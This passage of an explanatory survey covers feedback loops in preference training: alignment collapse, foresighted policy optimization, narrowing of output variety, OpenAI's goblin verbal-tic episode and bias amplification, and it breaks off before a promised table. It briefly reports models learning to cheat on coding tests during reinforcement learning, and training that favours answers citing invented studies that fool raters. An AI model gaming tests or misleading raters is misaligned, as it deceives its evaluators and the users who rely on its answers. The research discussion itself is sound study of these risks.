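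Leaving out the steering term can lead to a failure they call *alignment collapse*. The policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those answers sustains the reward model's errors instead of removing them. In their explanation, the policy has already moved on to another error by the time retraining has corrected the first.

### A toy case of collapse

In Gauthier and colleagues' simplest simulation, an "answer" is a list of 50 numbers. The first three represent things people care about, and the other 47 are irrelevant features. True utility peaks at 10, when the first three are all 2 and the rest are 0. Their plot reduces the list to two dimensions, the overall size of the three useful numbers and the overall size of the other 47.

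The reward model multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The three useful weights start near 1 and the others near 0, all with small random errors. In each of 300 rounds, the policy takes one step to increase the reward minus a penalty for large numbers, which replaces the KL penalty. The reward model then receives the true utility of this one answer and adjusts its weights slightly to reduce its error.

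Under standard training, the irrelevant numbers grew and true utility fell. With the steering correction, the policy ended close to the ideal.

Honest feedback didn't prevent the collapse because each label scores a whole answer and doesn't show which features produced the score. Gauthier and colleagues prove this for an idealized version in which the policy finds its best answer in every round. That answer is proportional to the weights, so each correction multiplies all 50 weights by the same factor, and the 47 accidental weights always keep their original share.

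The policy in this version also overshoots the best answer in the direction it moves. With the simulation's settings and random errors of average size, the formula gives a final utility of about 3.9, compared with about 6.0 for that best answer.

Yet the reward model scores the answer that the policy ends up giving almost exactly right. Its errors are on other answers, which nobody rates because the policy never gives them. The policy and the reward model have reached a stable point that is far from optimal, and comparing the rewards with new ratings of the policy's answers would not reveal the problem to a developer.

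### Foresighted policy optimization

The remedy that Gauthier and colleagues propose, *foresighted policy optimization* (FPO), adds the missing term to the policy's objective. The exact version would require inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter of the reward model. They therefore ignore the curvature, and consider only how training on an answer would change that answer's own reward. When raters give numerical labels and the reward model minimizes squared error, this leaves

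correction = −γ × (reward − true label) × (sensitivity of the reward)

where γ sets the strength of the correction, and sensitivity is the squared length of the reward's gradient.

Suppose the sensitivity is 1 and γ is 0.5, so that the corrected score is halfway between the current reward and the label. The sound answer to the bread question, which includes a test for the dough, has a reward of 2 and a label of 2.5. Another answer, which cites an invented study, has a reward of 3 and a label of 1. Standard training favours the answer with the invented study because its reward is higher. After correction, the sound answer scores 2.25 and the other scores 2, so training favours the sound answer.

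This version needs the true label before anyone has rated the answer. A second version, called *lookahead*, estimates the error from the two most recent reward models. If retraining has just lowered an answer's reward, the old reward was probably too high, so the correction counts against that answer.

Gauthier and colleagues tried both on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta. For each of 500 prompts, the policy wrote eight short answers, and they trained it to imitate the highest-scoring one. A frozen copy of the same Llama model supplied the preferences. The resulting policies then answered 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, judged pairs of answers without being told which policy had written them.

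| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true labels against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with true labels against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

Some answers clearly improved. When asked how long to wait before reporting a missing person, the standard policy gave a waiting period of 24 to 48 hours, while lookahead FPO advised filing a report as soon as possible. But FPO with true labels declined to say which vaccines permanently alter DNA, while the standard policy correctly answered "none". All three policies scored about the same on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

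The larger improvement is weak evidence for foresight, because the correction in that version of FPO used the true preferences when choosing among the eight answers, and standard training didn't have them. A policy with that information should do better whether or not it accounts for the next reward model.

Lookahead FPO is the fairer test, and its advantage is small. Almost half the comparisons were ties. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test on a single training run, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. The estimate did work well, though, and had the correct sign for 93% of the candidate answers.

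The preferences in this experiment also had little to do with truth. The frozen Llama model rated an answer by the probability it assigned to the words, so the correction with true preferences favoured answers that the original model might well have given. Part of the correction's success may come from keeping the policy close to its starting point, which a stronger KL penalty could also do. The comparison leaves out the original model, so it doesn't show whether standard training had made the answers worse.

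### How far the argument carries

The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, which isn't true of neural networks. Gauthier and colleagues checked a small network at 81 points during training and found directions of downward curvature at all of them. In such cases, the retrained weights may jump to quite different values, and the formula for dφ*/dθ can get the size or even the direction of the change wrong.

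They also report that the simplified correction pointed in nearly the same direction as one that included the curvature, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96 (1 would mean identical directions). This supports leaving the curvature out, but it doesn't show that either version predicts how the reward model will change, since both come from the same derivation. Retraining the reward model on slightly different answers and measuring the change would test that more directly.

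Another assumption is that the reward model trains nearly to convergence between policy updates. The Llama experiment was far from this, since it updated only the reward model's final layer, by a small amount, once every four prompts. A commercial developer who fully retrains the reward model between rounds comes closer to meeting this assumption, but usually trains on old comparisons too. If every round adds the same number of comparisons, the newest make up a quarter of the data by the fourth round, which weakens the policy's influence on the next reward model.

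Keeping old data also helped in Gauthier and colleagues' tests. With a small neural network as the reward model and a memory of the last 50 answers, standard training ended far from the best answer. Keeping the full history let training approach the best answer without a steering correction, although a memory of 500 wasn't consistently enough. Enlarging the network's two layers from 32 to 256 units also largely prevented this collapse.

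These results agree with Wolf and colleagues' finding that pooling all the comparisons works best. The two groups mostly studied different loops, which would explain why overoptimization shrinks over the rounds in Wolf and colleagues' study while standard training collapses in Gauthier and colleagues'. Gauthier and colleagues kept training the same policy, against a reward model with little capacity or a short memory. When Wolf and colleagues also continued from the latest policy, with a limited sample of the data, their policy failed too. Alignment collapse therefore looks like a real risk for certain designs rather than the usual outcome of iterative RLHF. For most developers, the obvious things to try before FPO would be a larger reward model and a complete archive of comparisons.

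### Foresight needs truthful labels

One advantage of standard training is that, while the reward model is frozen, the policy gets no reward for influencing the next one. FPO deliberately rewards this influence, and whether that makes the assistant safer depends on what the labels measure.

The reason is clearest with numerical labels. If a reward model has a freely adjustable constant and fits its labels by least squares, its average reward on the training answers must equal their average label, because otherwise shifting the constant would improve the fit. So if developers retrain it to convergence on the current policy's answers alone, F(θ) is the average label minus the KL penalty. Fully foresighted training therefore maximizes the labels that people will give. If those labels are truthful, it maximizes true quality, even when the reward model is too simple to represent quality properly.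 If answers can earn high labels by misleading raters, it favors those answers too. Bradley–Terry training uses comparisons, which determine only the differences between rewards, so the equality doesn't hold exactly there, but the result still depends on the labels.

The bread example shows how the same correction can work in either direction:

| Answer | Current reward | Label | Corrected score |
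|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 2 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Invented study, which raters check | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Invented study, which raters believe | 1.5 | 5 | 3.25 |

In the last row, the reward model hasn't yet learned that such citations impress raters, so standard training would favor the sound answer, by 2 to 1.5. The correction treats the answer with the invented study as underrated and selects it instead. Foresight thus speeds up the discovery of answers that fool people in ways the reward model hasn't yet learned.

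Raters do make this kind of mistake. Bai and colleagues told their raters that lying isn't helpful, but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. They found that raters often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. The researchers agreed with their raters' choices only about 63% of the time. Errors like these would affect standard iterative RLHF too, since each round trains the reward model on what raters like. The errors would matter more under FPO, and more still if the assistant had already changed its raters' judgement.

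Truthful labels are not always enough either. If a model's better answers also tend to share an unwanted bias, accurate judgements of quality will reward the bias too. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) found that five rounds of retraining reduced such a bias but also lowered answer quality.

A leader–follower game can also help developers decide which labels to collect. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) train two policies to find weaknesses in a group of preference models, which predict which of two answers people prefer. The leader writes an answer intended to limit disagreement among the models. The follower then writes an alternative intended to make them disagree as much as possible, and people can label the resulting pair. In small experiments with simulated preferences, the trained policies found more pairs on which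 the models' average prediction was wrong than untrained policies did.

This search can run separately from the assistant, so the assistant gets no reward for influencing its own reward model. The search will miss errors that all the preference models share, because the models won't disagree about them. The pairs it finds are useful only if labelers can tell which answer is better, and these pairs may be harder to judge than ordinary ones.

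## How repeated selection narrows what a model says

A feedback loop can also form without a reward model, when a developer trains the next model directly on the answers people picked. That model then generates the answers people choose from in the next round, so a preference that is barely noticeable in one comparison can eventually determine most of what the model produces.

### Two styles and a slight preference

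Suppose a model answers the bread question accurately, either with a checklist (style A) or with a short prose explanation (style B). A user sees two answers sampled from the model and picks one, and the developer trains the next model to imitate the chosen answers. When the two answers differ in style, users pick A 55% of the time.

Let p be A's share of the model's answers. With probability p², both candidates are in style A, so the user can only pick A. With probability 2p(1 − p) there is one of each, and A wins 55% of these contests. If the next model copies the picks exactly, A's new share is

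p² + 0.55 × 2p(1 − p) = p + 0.1 × p(1 − p)

A's share rises from 50% to 52.5% after one round, 73% after 10, 88.5% after 20 and 98% after 40. Users' taste hasn't changed, and they would still choose B over A in 45% of direct comparisons.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest at an even mix and shrinks as one style disappears, so selection slows as it removes the variety it depends on. The mix narrows faster when users choose among more candidates. With a very large number of candidates, each round would multiply the odds of A against B by 55/45, and A would reach 98% in 20 rounds instead of 40.

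Now suppose that a fifth of each round's training set is *reference data*, which comes from outside the loop, such as answers that people wrote. If half of the reference data is checklists and half is prose, A's next share is 0.8 × (p + 0.1 × p(1 − p)) + 0.1. This equals p when p is about 60%, and A's share settles there from any starting point.

| Reference data in each round | Where A's share settles |
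|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1% | 95% |
| 5% | 80% |
| 20% | 60% |
| 50% | 52% |

Reference data guarantees B a minimum share of the training data. If a fifth of every training set is reference data, split evenly between A and B, then B makes up at least 10% of the set, however few users pick it. That minimum shrinks if the reference data is less varied. If 90% of the reference answers were checklists like A, A's share would settle at 93%.

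### What the picks maximize

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this result. It assumes that users choose among K candidates with probabilities proportional to exp(reward), which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options. It also assumes that the rewards stay fixed and that each new model imitates the users' picks perfectly.

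When K is very large, each round multiplies an answer's probability by exp(reward) and then rescales, so after t rounds the multiplier is exp(t × reward). The result is the optimal RLHF policy with β = 1/t. For example, 20 rounds of picking and imitating have the same effect as RLHF with β = 0.05. The developer doesn't need a reward model or a record of the answers users rejected to get this effect.

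Repeated selection is largely good for a developer because users like each model better than the last. The average of exp(reward) rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. But that variance eventually falls to zero, and in the limit the model gives only the answers that tie for the highest reward, in the same relative proportions as the first model. Variety among equally liked answers can therefore survive, at least in theory, but an answer disappears in the limit if users prefer another one even 55% of the time.

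Selection can also narrow a model in ways nobody intended. Ferbach and colleagues tested this with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 images, selected 2,500 according to a reward and retrained the model. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that an image showed an airplane, airplanes came to dominate the output. They then changed the reward to the classifier's confidence in whichever class it rated most likely. This rule favours no particular class, yet the class proportions still became more and more unequal, because the classifier's confidence is higher for some classes than for others. When real photographs made up two-thirds of the data, the classes stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

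Their theorem on mixing also limits how far the model can move from the reference data, but only if there is a lot of that data. With two candidates per choice, more than half of the training set must be reference data. With the four pictures that Midjourney shows, it must be more than three-quarters. The two-style example settles with far less, so these thresholds look conservative, but they assume that people choose honestly. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that adding a limited amount of real data to CIFAR-10 training was not enough when someone had chosen the generated images maliciously.

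Models that retrain on unselected outputs also lose rare content, but this is a separate effect, caused by chance rather than by anyone's preferences.

In practice, a developer filters what the model learns, and users then select again by deciding what to share or upvote. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Game*, modelled the two taking turns. If the developer and the public share some favourites, only those survive. If they share none, the developer's favourites survive and the public only chooses among them. The developer has this advantage partly because, in this setup, its selection determines what the next model learns, while the public's only adds to the data pool. If both selections shaped the model equally, the formula from Ferbach and colleagues would favour the answer with the highest total reward, even if neither side ranked it first. In either version,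 content that only one side values tends to disappear.

### When taste follows the model

Ferbach and colleagues' users never change their minds. In the model of Wei and colleagues, users gradually come to like what they see. Two equations describe each round:

next share of x = (1 − η) × reference share of x + η × current share of x × H(x)

next taste = (1 − ρ) × current taste + ρ × average features of the new model's outputs

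Here η is the fraction of the training set that users picked from the model's outputs, and the rest is reference data. Selection multiplies the share of output x by H(x). In the two-style example, H for style A is 1 + 0.1 × (1 − p). Taste is a list of numbers, one for each feature of an output, and users prefer outputs whose features match it. The rate ρ sets how quickly taste changes.

Without reference data, each possible output has its own end state, in which the model produces only that output and users' taste matches it exactly. If users' taste were fixed, their preferences would determine which output wins. Because taste changes here, the winner also depends on where the model and its users started.

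The theorem about reaching these end states applies only when one output already has a large lead over the others. If outputs have nothing in common, the theorem requires that this output make up more than 87.5% of what the model produces at the start, and that taste already be close to it. The experiments suggest that the same end states can be reached from much weaker starting conditions.

Wei and colleagues also used CIFAR-10. Each round, they generated 10,000 images, selected 5,000 according to the simulated taste, and retrained the model. When the taste initially favoured airplanes, their share rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When it favoured cats, cats came to dominate instead. With 90% real photographs in each training set, both runs stayed close to an even mix, and with 50%, airplanes levelled off at around half.

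They repeated the test with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on news stories about four topics. With no reference data and an initial preference for sports, sports stories made up more than 90% of the output within ten rounds. Adding reference data again reduced the share of sports stories, but the results were less regular. GPT-2 produced the topics in uneven proportions even when it trained only on an even mix of real stories, and world news ended at about 12% of the output whether reference data made up 50% or 90% of the training set.

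A second theorem guarantees that, with enough reference data, the model reaches the same end state from any starting point. The amount required is impractically large. At the strength of preference used in the experiments, users' picks would have to make up less than one ten-billionth of the training set, yet a share of one tenth caused no trouble in the image experiments. A developer would therefore have to find out by experiment how much reference data is enough.

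These experiments are better evidence about selection than about drifting taste. The simulated users kept about 82% of their original taste through 20 rounds, and Wei and colleagues attribute the differences between runs to the amount of reference data. When they raised ρ from 0.01 to 0.3, airplanes came to dominate more slowly. Taste first moved towards the model's mixed output, which weakened the preference for airplanes, but the preference strengthened again once airplanes became common. Drift can therefore delay the narrowing as well as make it harder to reverse. No people took part, so the runs don't show whether real tastes change this way.

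Wei and colleagues also worked out how to choose reference data cheaply. They gave each class an invented collection cost and required that frogs, horses, ships and trucks each remain at least 8% of the output.

| Reference data | Share of training set | Rarest protected class after 20 rounds | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal parts of all ten classes | 50% | 5.9% | 41,000 |
| Equal parts of all ten classes | 80% | 9.7% | 65,600 |
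| Chosen by their method | 33% | 8.4% | 44,043 |

The chosen data was 97% frogs, horses, ships and trucks, with a few cars. Reference data can consist mostly of whatever selection would otherwise remove, even if it doesn't look like the output a developer wants. But the developer has to know in advance which classes selection would remove, and the method guarantees nothing for classes the developer hasn't identified.

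### Which answers people compare

The KL penalty towards a reference policy might seem to do the same job as reference data. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, show why it may not. They analyse identity preference optimization (IPO), a method that trains the policy directly on comparisons and has an exact solution:

new probability of an answer ∝ reference probability × exp(win rate / β)

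The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and β is the weight of the KL penalty. An answer's win rate is its average chance of beating an answer from the pool that developers sample for comparison. The formula looks like the RLHF solution with the win rate in place of the reward, but the win rate, unlike a fixed reward, depends on which answers are in the pool.

Suppose there are three answers to a question. The best beats a good one 70% of the time and a poor one 95% of the time, and the good one beats the poor one 90% of the time. Each also has a 50% chance against a copy of itself. With β at 0.1 and a reference policy that treats them equally, the pool changes the result:

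| Pool of answers for comparison | Win rate of best answer | Win rate of good answer | Odds of best against good |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three equally often | 72% | 57% | 4.5 to 1 |
| 45% best, 45% good, 10% poor | 64% | 45% | 6.4 to 1 |

When the pool contains many poor answers, the best answer and a good one both win most of their comparisons, so their win rates are similar. An on-policy pool contains fewer poor answers because training has already made them rare. The good answer is then compared with the best one more often, and its win rate falls further behind. Chen and colleagues prove that this sharpening occurs under certain conditions on people's preferences, such as when a few good answers stand out from a long tail of poor ones. For some other training objectives, the pool makes no difference if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly.

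Sharpening can be useful. An answer that narrowly beats every rival should rank first, but if the pool is full of poor answers, IPO can rank it below an answer that beats the poor ones by a wider margin. Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed pool avoids this mistake for all preferences, but a pool chosen to suit the preferences can. The pools in their proof lean towards the better answers, as on-policy sampling tends to.

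### Collapse, cycles and stability

As in the warmth example, the long-run result depends on whether developers keep the reference policy fixed or move it towards the latest policy. Chen and colleagues describe this choice with a number α, where 0 means the reference policy stays fixed and 1 means the latest policy replaces it every time.

In the two-style example, A's win rate is 5 percentage points above B's whatever the pool, so with β at 0.1 each round adds 0.5 to the logarithm of A's odds. The reference policy carries over a fraction α of the previous round's logarithm. If the original reference policy produces both styles equally often, the logarithm settles at 0.5/(1 − α).

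| α | Where A's share settles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 73% |
| 0.9 | 99.3% |
| 1 | 100% |

Reference data, in the form of outside examples, guarantee B a minimum share of the training set. A reference policy, applied through a KL penalty, only discourages moving away from B and guarantees no minimum share. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that a more varied reference policy or pool cannot by itself prevent concentration in the long run. This is right when α is close to 1 or β is small, but with a fixed reference policy and a moderate penalty, as in the first row of the table, the concentration stays mild.

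These results apply to *strongly ordered* preferences, where people agree on a ranking and an answer's advantage doesn't shrink against answers further down it. Preferences can also run in a circle. Raters might prefer a precise answer to a friendly one, the friendly one to a brief one, and the brief one to the precise one, because they attend to a different quality in each pair. The policy may then chase the current winner forever. Suppose that each of three answers beats the next with probability ½ + a, and let λ be the on-policy share of the pool. The even mixture becomes unstable, and the policy oscillates around it, when

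α² + (aλ/β)²/3 > 1

If each answer beats the next 70% of the time, the pool is fully on-policy and α is 0.5, the policy oscillates when β is 0.1. When β is 0.2, it does not oscillate if it starts near the even mixture. If α is 1 instead, it oscillates at any β.

For preferences of any kind, the policy is certain to settle at a single point if

α + λS/(2β) < 1

where S (the spectral norm of the table of win probabilities, after subtracting ½ from each) grows as preferences get stronger. A developer can meet this condition with a fixed or slowly changing reference policy, a heavier KL penalty, or more comparisons of answers from outside the current policy. All of these also slow the policy's response to new feedback. And settling is not the same as staying varied: in the two-style example the condition allows any α below 0.75 with a fully on-policy pool, and just under that limit A's share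 settles at about 88%.

Chen and colleagues tested the equations on HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset of answers that people scored on several qualities. They took prompts with four answers, chose a quality at random for each pair of answers, and converted the difference in scores into a win probability. This gave 4,924 strongly ordered cases and only 118 cyclic ones, even though choosing qualities at random makes cycles more likely. Over 3,000 simulated rounds, raising α or lowering β made the ordered cases collapse and the cyclic ones swing more widely. Collapse therefore seems to be the more common danger, but the simulation only applies the formula repeatedly to four fixed answers, while a language model can write new ones.

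Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested repeated preference training on real language models. They gave a small model a trait, such as superstitious optimism. In each later cycle, they trained it to prefer the latest model's answers to the original model's, to simulate users who always like the newer style. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which, like IPO, learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. According to Chen and colleagues' analysis, DPO shows the same kinds of collapse and oscillation as IPO.

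The trait often grew until it was extreme when each cycle continued from the latest model and used it as the reference policy (α = 1). It mostly didn't grow when each cycle restarted from the original model, and in the one exception it stopped growing after the second cycle. These results fit the theory and Wolf and colleagues' finding that restarting from the SFT policy was the most reliable choice.

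By one of their measurements, the model's word choices at first became less predictable as its superstition grew, because it was expressing superstition in more ways. A model's attitude can therefore narrow without its wording becoming repetitive.

### Losing bad answers and losing good ones

A developer might object that this narrowing is the purpose of training, since a model that more often gives the answers people prefer is a better model. If style B had been a recipe that ruins the loaf, losing it would have done no harm.

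The picks don't show why B lost. A 55% win rate for A could mean that every user leans slightly towards checklists, or that 55% of users always want checklists and 45% always want prose. Both cases produce the same data and the same next model. If every user leans slightly towards checklists, users lose little when B disappears, but if users are split, the model gives nearly half of them the style they like less. It's also possible that B is correct and A merely looks more thorough. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) describes training methods that record similarly preferred answers as a tie instead of forcing one to lose, which would help when every user has only a slight preference. When users are split, a developer needs to know who made each pick.

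To find out which kind of loss occurs in practice, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, a family of open models with published versions from every training stage. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Averaged over 15 tasks, the two fully trained assistants kept 38% and 34% of the base model's variety. On tasks with checkable answers, they then worked out how much of the lost variety had been variety among correct answers:

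| Task | Share of the loss that was among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following explicit instructions | 83% |
| Mathematics | 57–64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | Under 10% |

The objection is therefore mostly right about HumanEval but mostly wrong about instruction-following. Losing variety among correct answers doesn't always matter, since a pupil needs only one sound solution to an equation, but variety can still help in mathematics. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's score on school mathematics problems by 24 points, but raised one trained assistant's score by only 0.4 points because its answers were nearly all the same. That assistant still scored much higher on a single try, at 93% against the base model's 56%.

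Losing a minority answer would matter most in stories and on contested political questions, where there is no answer key to separate the two kinds of loss. On story prompts, variety in meaning fell by 63%, while an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. On a set of value-laden conversations, one assistant lost 78% of its variety. Karouzos and colleagues caution that their measures cannot identify which viewpoints disappeared.

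These results don't show that repeated selection caused the loss of variety. The assistant that lost 78% had lost most of its variety during SFT on answers from just two other models, before any preference training. In the other assistant, more of the loss came from preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study that attributes the loss to DPO and finds that SFT preserves variety, so the stage responsible seems to depend on the model and its data. Narrowing can also occur without selection. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), thousands of tiny models were fitted to an artificial language, and most were less varied than the language itself.

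Evidence on commercial models is harder still to interpret. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that more than 70 language models repeat themselves and one another on open-ended requests. In its best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, the answers seemed to form two clusters, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, put a similar request 50 times to each of 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. The rest were spread across many images, including thieves, sculptors, glaciers and candles, rather than forming a second cluster.

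A model may still give an answer that has become rare if someone asks differently. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for unusual imagery across twelve topics, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34% of the answers they could classify, although the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. They also found that standard similarity scores exaggerate how much answers converge. *Artificial Hivemind* counts two answers as convergent if they score above 0.8, but 20–32% of pairs that express different ideas also score that high. Pairs of answers to the same prompt do so two to three times as often, so some of the convergence is real.

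These results lack a comparison with people, who have likened time to a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but dropped them because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

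## Habits passed between models through reused outputs

When developers reuse a model's answers as training examples, the next model learns the answers' wording and quirks as well as their content. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented case, in which a reward intended for one optional ChatGPT personality led several models to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in unrelated answers.

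### How the goblins spread

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. The increases did not look especially alarming. Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared.

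ChatGPT let users choose a personality. One option, "Nerdy", used a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that asked for playful language. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per answer with Nerdy as without it.

The prompt explained some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training was adding to it. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

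That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as creature words became more common under the prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. Some of the answers the model generated during reinforcement learning then became SFT examples. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

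OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. Although GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt not to bring up such creatures unless they were relevant. The instruction appeared twice, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* (2026).

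### What OpenAI measured and what it inferred

| Link in the explanation | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The Nerdy reward favoured creature words | Higher scores in 76.2% of audited datasets | Measured |
| Nerdy training spread the habit to other answers | Mentions rose in parallel with and without the prompt | Inferred from the parallel rise |
| Creature words entered GPT-5.5's SFT data | A search found many examples | Measured, but with no published frequency |
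| Those examples passed the habit to GPT-5.5 | The habit outlived the personality | Inferred |

The parallel rise fits OpenAI's explanation, but some other reward could have caused the increase in both kinds of answer. Training a model without the Nerdy reward would have tested this, but OpenAI doesn't describe such a run. The evidence that reused examples passed the habit to GPT-5.5 is weaker, because that model began training before OpenAI had found the cause. The faulty reward may therefore have affected it directly as well as through the reused examples.

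The examples alone could have been enough. Suppose Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of the SFT data, the same as their share of ChatGPT's traffic, and developers had removed the Nerdy prompt from them. A model that imitated this mixture would mention goblins in ordinary answers about three times as often as its predecessor did.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested how a habit spreads between prompts in small open models. They used SFT to teach a model to mention goblins under various persona prompts. The habit appeared in 64% of answers under the prompt used in training, but in 0.4% under other prompts. Training the model first with no system prompt produced goblins in 46% of answers under the other prompts, and further training under a persona prompt raised this to 68%.

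So a habit learned under one personality may stay there until it also enters the model's ordinary answers. More training under that personality may then strengthen it everywhere. This would make reuse in SFT an important step in OpenAI's loop. But the spread that OpenAI observed happened during reinforcement learning, which can behave differently. When Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning on coding problems, the model learned to cheat on the tests under a prompt that called it an expert programmer. It cheated in 50% of its answers under that prompt and in 54% under a prompt that told it not to cheat.

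### Whether human feedback plants such habits

The goblins came from a reward that OpenAI had designed for a particular style. Ordinary preference data might also cause verbal habits, such as the overuse of "delve" and "intricate" that readers noticed in early chatbots. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) reports that an earlier study by Juzek and Ward found no evidence that model architecture, the method of choosing tokens or the raw training text caused this overuse.

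In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) looked for the effect in Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that Meta released in a base version and an "Instruct" version trained with preference data. They gave each version the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and had it write the rest. The Instruct version used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, against 0.6 for the base model, and "underscore" 125 times, against 4. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and all but one of these were also more common in its text than in the real second halves of the abstracts.

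The Instruct version had also been through SFT and safety training, so this comparison couldn't isolate the effect of preferences. Juzek and Ward therefore recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where technology companies often hire their raters. Participants chose between pairs of abstracts with similar content and length, one of which contained more of the overused words. They favoured the abstract with more of these words in 52.4% of the 4,039 choices left after the researchers removed careless responses.

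How much this could affect a model depends on the KL penalty. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a difference in reward of 0.096. Optimal RLHF would then multiply the odds of the preferred text by 2.6 with β at 0.1, and by about 120 with β at 0.02. Even this slight preference could therefore produce a noticeable habit, but the experiment doesn't show that it did in Llama. "Nuanced" had the largest increase of any word, yet in pairs where the abstract with more overused words contained it, people chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have become conspicuous enough to put people off.

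Preference training doesn't always produce such tics. *Not X, but When* (2026) counted a stock Mandarin construction, which occurred 2.4 to 8.7 times per 10,000 characters in commercial models' output and 0.9 times in human writing. None of the 12 open models it tested exceeded 1.4, although two had been through preference training. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* and concluded that preference training is a plausible source of overused words but that the mechanism remains unsettled. They found few comparable measurements of the newest models.

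Preference data may not record anyone's preference. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) reports that half of the pairs used to train the open model OLMo 3 match an answer from a larger model, Qwen 3 32B, with one from a much smaller model. No judge compared the two answers, so the larger model's answer is treated as better by default, along with any verbal habits it contains.

### When reuse amplifies a bias

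A habit in the training data may grow, persist or fade as each model trains on the previous model's outputs. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) gives a condition under which the habit stays bounded.

One example is a set of photographs of women who work in healthcare, two-thirds labelled "nurse" and one-third "doctor", with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A model that always picks the likelier label will label every new photograph "nurse". If adding these photographs doubles the size of the dataset, the share labelled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%. A model that labels a random two-thirds of the new photographs "nurse" and the rest "doctor" keeps the share at 67%, but it is right only 56% of the time, compared with 67% for the first model.

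Taori and Hashimoto call a training method *uniformly faithful* if the bias of the model's outputs stays within δ of the bias of its training data, whatever labels the data contain. Suppose that each round adds m examples from people and k from the latest model, and that the developer keeps all the old data. The model's bias then never differs from that of the original human data by more than

δ × (m + k)/m

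The formula comes from finding the point where the bias in the data stops changing. Let x be the extra bias in the data. The model adds at most δ to it, and the model's outputs make up k/(m + k) of each new batch, so the bias holds steady when x = (x + δ) × k/(m + k). This gives x = δk/m, and the model's own bias is δ higher. If 80% of new examples come from the model, the limit on the model's bias is 5δ. At 50% it is 2δ, and with no new human data the formula gives no limit.

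In the first test, an image classifier learned from pictures, half of which showed dogs. Over about 90 rounds in which the model labelled 80% of the new pictures, its share of "dog" predictions rose by only 0.8 percentage points. Its accuracy improved by 1.6 points because the dataset had grown tenfold. Reusing a model's own labels can therefore be worthwhile even when it adds a little bias.

The other tests were less stable. In one, a model labelled the people in photographs of activities such as cooking. In the others, GPT-2 completed sentences from a dataset chosen for its toxic language, using one of two methods. *Beam search* looks for the most probable continuation, while *nucleus sampling* draws at random from the likely tokens. The table gives results with 80% of new data from the model:

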